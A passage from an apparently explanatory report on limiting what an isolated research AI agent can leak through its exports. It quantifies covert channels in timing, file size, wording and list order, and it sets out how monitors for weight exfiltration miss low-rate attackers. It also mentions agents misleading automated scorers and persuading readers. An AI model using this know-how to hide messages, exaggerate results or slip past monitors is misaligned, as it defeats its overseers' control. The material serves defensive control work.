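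If the agent can finish at any second of a 24-hour run, it has 86,400 possible finishing times, so its choice of time can carry up to 16.4 bits. The limit falls to 10.5 bits if outsiders learn only the minute, and to 4.6 bits if they learn only the hour. The length of an output file can also carry information. A file of 0 to 100,000 bytes has 100,001 possible lengths, so the agent's choice of length can carry up to 16.6 bits.

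Someone who can read the whole file already knows its length, so the length adds nothing to the 800,000-bit limit. The length matters when outsiders can't read the contents. For example, if staff encrypt an approved report and email it to a customer, anyone watching the network could still see the size of the message and when it was sent.

Release time can add a lot of information to a small export, but it adds very little to a large one. If the agent chooses one of 16 answers and the second of the day at which to release it, there are about 1.4 million combinations, or 20.4 bits. The answer accounts for 4 of those bits and the release time for the other 16.4. Restricting the answers without also controlling the release time would therefore leave the agent able to send most of that information.

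In the example laboratory, staff collect the export at the end of a fixed 24-hour run, so the agent can't directly choose when that happens. It could still affect how long the review takes, since a complicated report takes longer to check than a simple one. But reviewers' breaks and other work also affect the publication time, which makes it a noisy signal. A fixed release time would remove the timing channel, and a standard file size would remove the size channel.

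### Code that runs outside

Unlike a written report, exported code can act when someone runs it. At about 40 characters per line, 100 kilobytes is enough for 2,500 lines of code. The upper limit still applies to the information the program carries out of the sandbox, but not to what the program does afterwards. On a computer with an internet connection, it might copy the user's files, delete them or contact an outside server.

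An agent that exports code can leak information without an outsider recognising a message, because a user only has to run the program. Employees helped the Ramsay malware cross air gaps in a similar way, by moving infected programs between networks. The risk extends to files that staff may not think of as software, such as spreadsheets and other documents, because these can also contain small programs.

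Reading the code before running it helps, but *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why it isn't enough. Thompson altered a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. When the altered compiler translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. The login program's source code did not reveal the change.

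Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed Thompson's changes, so he found a way to hide them. People use an existing compiler to translate a new version of the compiler. Thompson made the altered compiler add his changes to every new compiler it produced, and then removed them from the source code. Both programs were still compromised, even though their source code was now clean. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

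The lecture is a strong argument against exporting programs that the agent has already compiled, since a compiled program may not match its source code. It is a weaker argument against exporting only source code, because if staff compile that code outside with tools the agent has never touched, the agent can't alter the compiler. Exporting a compiler or any other tool that builds software calls for more caution, because the tool could affect every program later built with it.

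Thompson's trick also has a known countermeasure, which is to check the compiler with a second compiler. A note on an annotated copy of his lecture refers to a later doctoral dissertation on this method. The check can show whether a compiler matches its source code, but not whether the source code is safe.

Source code can be harmful even without a compromised compiler. Thompson observed that his alteration would be called a bug if it weren't deliberate. A reviewer who finds a security flaw in an agent's program can't tell from the code alone whether the agent intended it. A flaw the reviewer misses is just as dangerous whether or not it was intended. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more, but that doesn't help much when the author is an agent the laboratory has isolated because it doesn't fully trust it.

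Staff can avoid some of this risk by exporting a program's results without the program itself. This works for projects that aim to measure something, but not for those that aim to produce better software.

### Influence on readers

An export can also cause harm through its visible content. The agent might exaggerate a result, leave out a failed experiment or recommend giving the next agent an internet connection. Any of these can do harm if a reader believes the report and acts on it, even without a hidden message, a shared key or an accomplice.

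Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that even a perfectly confined Oracle can affect the world through its answers, and might persuade its operators to give it more control. They deliberately assume an extremely intelligent system, so their argument is a poor guide to how likely this is with current agents. They also mention informal games in which one person played the Oracle and tried to persuade another to release it. The Oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. But these were conversations between people, in which the Oracle player could answer objections, and an agent that hands over one report at the end of a run can't do that.

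An accurate answer can still be misleading. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that if an Oracle aims to give the answer most likely to come true, and has a lot of freedom in how to phrase it, it may choose wording that makes the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate a similar effect with 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to the Oracle's published profit forecasts. Each company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast.

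In one example, a company would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast. If the Oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8, so the forecast is too low. If it predicts 10.5, the company makes exactly 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by predicting 10.5, and anyone who checked afterwards would find the forecast correct.

To fix this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the Oracle only on rare occasions when no person sees its answer and an automatic system checks it. The Oracle then gains nothing by influencing readers, so its best forecast for this company is 6. The method needs questions a machine can score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for instance, the operators would have to test the treatment on the occasions when the answer stays hidden. The method would be hard to apply to an open-ended report whose value depends on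 expert judgement.

When people judge a report by reading it, they may reward an agent for being convincing as well as for being right. A research agent could exaggerate its results just to get a better score, much as OpenAI's agents tried to mislead their automated scorer.

Limiting the export's size gives little protection against this, for the reason Schroeder de Witt gave about covert channels. If staff ask whether a new chemical is safe to handle, the agent needs only one bit to answer with a false "yes".

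Open claims are easier to check than hidden messages, because the reviewer can see which claims to test. Staff can repeat a calculation, ask another expert or run the key experiment again. But repeating an experiment can take as long as the original run, and it won't reveal results the agent left out.

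## Controls on what leaves the sandbox

A laboratory that wants research from its agent has to let something out, but it can control the route, amount, form and timing. In the example laboratory, staff carry the export out on a new disk after each run. A larger organisation might use a permanent link instead and pass every export through several checks before anyone outside receives it.

### One-way links

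A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Many diodes use an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so software can't reverse the flow.

The protection depends on which way the diode points. A diode pointing into a secret network lets data in but not out through that link. A diode pointing out of the sandbox stops outsiders from sending the agent commands or programs, but it still carries every file the agent sends, including any messages hidden in those files.

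The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends diodes for one-way links because they make it harder for an attacker to break in and take data out by the same path. A research agent is already inside, so it needs only the path out. A diode that only lets data out would still stop an accomplice from answering the agent's questions or telling it what to send next. It would also stop the agent from finding out whether a message had arrived.

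A sandbox with a permanent link of any kind is no longer air-gapped. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that such a link is likely to undermine the benefits of isolation unless it has thorough controls. If only one small file leaves the sandbox each day, moving it on a new disk each time is simpler than maintaining a link.

The main drawback of a diode is that it makes transfers less reliable. On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges each message and the sender repeats any that go missing. A diode blocks those acknowledgments, so the sender cannot detect losses and has to send extra data in advance. The example laboratory could send its 100-kilobyte export three times and have the receiver compare the copies. This would be much more burdensome for a system that transfers terabytes.

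### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device called the Pump for networks that need acknowledgements. It passes messages from a less secret "low" system to a more secret "high" one. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing Channels* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012) explains that a user on the high side can encode information in the timing of the acknowledgements, which have to travel back to the low side.

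This timing channel can be large. Suppose a laboratory sends one gigabyte of scientific papers into its sandbox as a million messages of one kilobyte each. If the agent could make each acknowledgement fast or slow, it could send out up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is more than the example laboratory's whole daily export.

The Pump stores each incoming message and acknowledges it on the high system's behalf. It delays each acknowledgement by a random time based on the high system's average speed over recent messages, so the low system doesn't see how long the high system took over each one. The average still has to follow the high system's real speed, or messages would arrive faster than it could accept them. Some information can therefore get through in gradual changes of speed. For this reason, *Design and assurance strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1998)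 describes the aim as minimising leaks.

In a laboratory, the sandbox is the high side, so the Pump would protect deliveries to the agent but would not control exports. The example laboratory does not need the Pump, because staff carry data in on a disk, which requires no acknowledgement. The Pump could be more useful to a company that feeds data to thousands of runs over a network. But Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, looking back on more than ten years of work on it, report difficulties with both manufacturing and certification.

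### Guarded transfer systems

Governments often move files between secret and less secret networks through a guarded transfer system called a cross-domain solution. It blocks everything by default and releases only data that meets its owners' rules. It may check where a file came from, whether its contents fit the expected format and whether someone has approved its release. It also records each decision to release or block a file for later investigation.

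Such a system can stop a file that is marked secret or has an unexpected type, but it is much weaker against steganography. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data. A system that handles complex files can reduce the capacity of a hidden channel but is unlikely to eliminate it. Searching for forbidden words won't stop a deliberate leak either.

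The directorate's current rules require a cross-domain solution between any Australian network classified SECRET or TOP SECRET and any network in another security domain. Incoming and outgoing data must take isolated paths with independent checks. Separate paths would also help a laboratory prevent persistence, because a filter that handled both inputs and exports might carry information from one run to the next. The 2019 guidance recommends resetting filters for complex files between sessions, much as the laboratory resets its agent.

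The directorate expects these systems to cost significantly more to run than others of similar size, partly because they need vetted staff and specialist administrators. It suggests that some organisations change how they work to avoid needing one.

In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejects the idea that cross-domain security is a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and that it is phasing out its older designs for importing and exporting data. The new guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from them. A laboratory with valuable model weights could meet that description, but many university research groups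 wouldn't.

### Limits on size and rate

Measuring how much data leaves a system is much easier than judging what the data means. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limit so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its infrastructure would find it very difficult to copy a model before being detected.

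The approach works because weights are so large. If a secret has size *S* and at most *R* can leave per day, copying the whole secret takes at least

t = S/R days.

Under the example laboratory's limit of 100 kilobytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 27,000 years. With a limit of 274 megabytes a day, more than 2,700 times looser, it would still take ten years, but more than eight million 256-bit cryptographic keys could leave every day. To protect a single key for one day, the laboratory would have to limit that day's exports to less than 32 bytes.

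Delay also reduces the value of a model more than that of many short secrets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may no longer be valuable by the time a thief has spent months or years copying it. A laboratory can replace its keys often, but a thief who has already copied old files can still decrypt them with the old key.

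The calculation assumes that the thief needs the full terabyte. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

A limit on outgoing data is more restrictive when more data legitimately has to leave. A limit of 100 kilobytes a day is enough for a long paper, but not for a large dataset or a newly trained model. Limiting outgoing data is harder for a company that serves customers, because its data centres may handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a day. If it sent out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, an attacker who controlled all the answers could remove a one-terabyte model in a day without exceeding the usual volume.

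### Fixed formats and plain text

A fixed format limits an export to particular fields, such as a sample number, a temperature and a test result. A simple program can compare each field with a list of allowed values and reject anything else. A form with 20 fields of ten choices each can carry at most 66 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least four exports. However, an agent that discovered something unexpected would have no field for it.

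Most research needs prose and figures, but staff can still convert these to a plain standard form. The Australian guidance describes software that takes a file apart, removes everything that doesn't fit the specification for its type and builds a clean version. Converting a word-processor document to plain text removes comments, earlier drafts and embedded programs. Conversion doesn't remove a message hidden in the choice of words, because the words stay the same.

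Rounding numbers can remove a lot of room for hidden data. Each decimal digit can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Rounding a table of 1,000 measurements from 15 digits each to three removes up to 39,900 bits, enough for 155 keys of 256 bits each. The lost digits are usually meaningless in a laboratory measurement, but they may matter to someone who wants to repeat a calculation exactly.

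Putting lists in a standard order also helps, because the order of 100 items can carry up to 525 bits, enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. Sorting the list alphabetically removes this hidden information and does little harm unless the order is part of the result.

Staff could go further and rewrite the report themselves. In the earlier example of a report with 40,000 bits of findings and 60,000 bits of freedom in the wording and layout, a complete rewrite would remove the agent's control over the 60,000 bits. But at 2,000 words a day, one person would need eight days to rewrite 16,000 words, and the agent would produce another report every day. A trusted language model could rewrite it faster, though staff would have to check that the meaning hadn't changed. The model would also need to be separate from the agent, and the agent must not be able to influence it.

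### Release on a schedule

Staff can stop the agent from signalling through release times by publishing every export at the same hour, for example at nine in the morning two days after the run. This is a stricter version of the Pump's approach, because the release time doesn't depend on the agent's speed at all.

A schedule works only if staff keep to it. If a complicated report sometimes misses its slot, outsiders can learn up to one bit a day from whether a release appears, or up to 365 bits a year, which is more than one key. The laboratory can avoid this by allowing plenty of time for review and publishing a placeholder of standard size when a report isn't ready. The placeholder should look the same as a real report to outsiders who can't read the contents, such as people watching encrypted traffic.

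A two-day delay rarely matters for a scientific paper, but it could matter a great deal if the agent finds a serious security flaw in software that people are using. An exception for urgent findings would partly restore the timing channel, since the agent could influence when staff use the exception.

### Checking outputs by recomputing them

Format and timing controls leave a report's wording mostly unchanged. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and inference verification tests whether the wording is what the model would have produced in normal operation.

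After a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a program called the sampler uses random numbers to choose one. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called the seed. Attackers who take over the server can replace the sampler's choices with other plausible tokens that encode hidden data.

Rinberg and colleagues propose recording every input, output and seed, then recomputing a random sample of the outputs on a separate, trusted server. With the same seed, an honest server should nearly always have chosen the same tokens. Some mismatches are expected because small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

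The verifier therefore accepts any token that rounding could reasonably explain. Let A_t be the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*, and |A_t| the number of tokens in it. An attacker who stays within these sets can leak at most

Σ log₂ |A_t| bits,

where the sum covers every position in the text. If only one token is acceptable, that position carries nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0.

In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. If two choices are acceptable at each of those positions, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token. A 100-kilobyte report of roughly 25,000 tokens could therefore hide about 500 bits. That is less than a hundredth of the 60,000 bits available in the wording of the earlier example, but still enough for a 256-bit key. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might also find prompts that leave the choice open more often.

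They tested the method on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction. The difference would matter to staff who had to investigate every alarm.

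Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel instead of one after another, which is typically three to ten times as fast. It can also check only a sample of the answers. If it checks 1% of them, there is a 99.996% chance that it will check at least one answer from a leak spread over 1,000. But it has only a 1% chance of checking the right answer if a key is hidden in just one, so a laboratory worried about keys would have to check every answer.

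### Later criticism and the problem of slow leaks

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a practical weakness in the 2025 method's alarm. Warr was also an author of the 2025 paper. They simulated streams of 250 answers and raised an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method would class as dangerous. This flagged nearly all of the harmless streams and missed every stream from one type of simulated attacker, which made only choices that were likely under the model.

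The test is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine results from many tokens. It also doesn't disprove their limit on how much an attacker can send while staying within the acceptable choices. But a laboratory couldn't use an alarm that goes off during almost all normal operation.

The new monitor combines evidence from many answers. It looks in each answer for mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding, and compares their frequency with the rate in trusted traffic. Let *A* be 1 if an answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q* be a cautious upper estimate of the normal rate. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

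1 + λ(A − q),

where λ, which the monitor sets from earlier answers, controls how strongly it reacts. In harmless traffic, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers average the scores for seven kinds of mismatch and raise an alarm at 200. Allowing for errors in estimating the normal rates, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%.

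The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. In every simulated stream, it detected the attacker that the older alarm had missed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who could also reconstruct the sampler's random numbers was harder to catch. On the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor always detected this attacker at 0.026 bits per token, but in only 5.6% of streams at 0.010 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected the attacker within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

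At that last rate, a company sending out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take nearly three years to leak a one-terabyte model. But one 100-kilobyte report could leak about 760 bits, almost enough for three keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets can still be stolen at such rates.

The guarantee against false alarms also requires the prompts, model and software to stay similar to those in the trusted traffic. A research agent may study batteries one day and proteins the next, so staff might have to measure the normal rates again for each project.

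### What inference verification assumes about the model

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verifier, its software and its logs are trustworthy, and that attackers can't predict which answers it will check. Their analysis also excludes side channels, so the method doesn't replace controls on timing or radio emissions. Their design allows for a verifier that is almost entirely air-gapped, and the example laboratory could keep one inside the sandbox on a machine the agent can't reach.

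A more serious limitation for a research agent is that the method assumes the model's normal output is harmless. It is meant to catch a compromised server that changes the model's choices. If the model itself has learned to hide messages, perhaps because someone tampered with its training, the trusted server will reproduce the same message and detect no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

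Inference verification would still help if an agent broke out of its virtual machine and took control of the software that runs the model. It would also reveal some faults and accidental changes. But a research report depends on files and program results as well as the model, so the laboratory would have to log all of these and repeat any calculations it wanted to verify.

### Results that a machine can check

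Staff can check some results without trusting the agent or knowing how it produced them. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the accepted rules. If staff run the checker on a clean machine, the agent can't make a false theorem pass unless the checker itself has a flaw. Staff still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof adds no assumptions.

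A valid proof can still carry a hidden message. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and each can be written with different names, comments and orders of steps. The checker accepts all of these versions, so a 100-kilobyte proof has the same upper limit on hidden information as any other file of that size.

The laboratory can narrow the export by releasing only the statement and the verdict. If staff choose the statement beforehand, the verdict can only be proved, disproved or undecided, so it carries at most 1.6 bits. The agent can't choose freely among these three, because the checker rejects any proof of a false statement. It can only withhold a proof it has found, which gives it a choice between two verdicts, or at most one bit.

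The laboratory loses most of that protection if the agent writes the statement. A 200-character formal statement could carry up to 1,600 bits. An agent that works on 1,000 statements could also send up to 1,000 bits by choosing which proofs to withhold.

| What leaves | What a check can establish | Most it can carry | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a theorem that staff chose | The theorem is true, false or undecided | 1.6 bits | The proof and its ideas |
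| Formal proof up to 100 kilobytes | The theorem is true | 800,000 bits | Nothing in the proof |
| Source code up to 100 kilobytes | The program passes the chosen tests | 800,000 bits | Nothing in the code |
| Prose up to 100 kilobytes | The claims that staff test are correct | 800,000 bits, or about 100,000 in typical English | Nothing in the report |

Releasing only the verdict on a proof loses a lot, because a proof often matters for its ideas as well as its conclusion. Mathematicians outside the sandbox would know that the theorem was true but couldn't use the method on another problem.

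A knowledgeable person reviewing prose and code can recognise a trade secret, an exaggerated claim or a program that contacts the internet for no good reason, none of which a proof checker tests for. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can become less reliable as the material gets longer or arrives more often. A daily report of 16,000 words is both long and frequent. Reading it once at 200 words a minute takes 80 minutes, not including the time needed to check its claims.

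Code takes longer to review. If a reviewer can check 300 lines an hour, 2,500 lines need more than eight hours. Automated tests can reduce the work, but they show only how the program behaves in the tested cases. A proof checker can cover every case if staff have a formal specification of what the program should do, but writing one can be a large project. Even then, the program could carry a message in its layout or names.

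In mathematics, staff can recover some of the lost explanation by reading the proof inside the air gap and writing their own summary for release. The agent would then influence the ideas in the summary but not its wording. This requires someone who can understand the proof well enough to explain it, which might take weeks for a difficult result.
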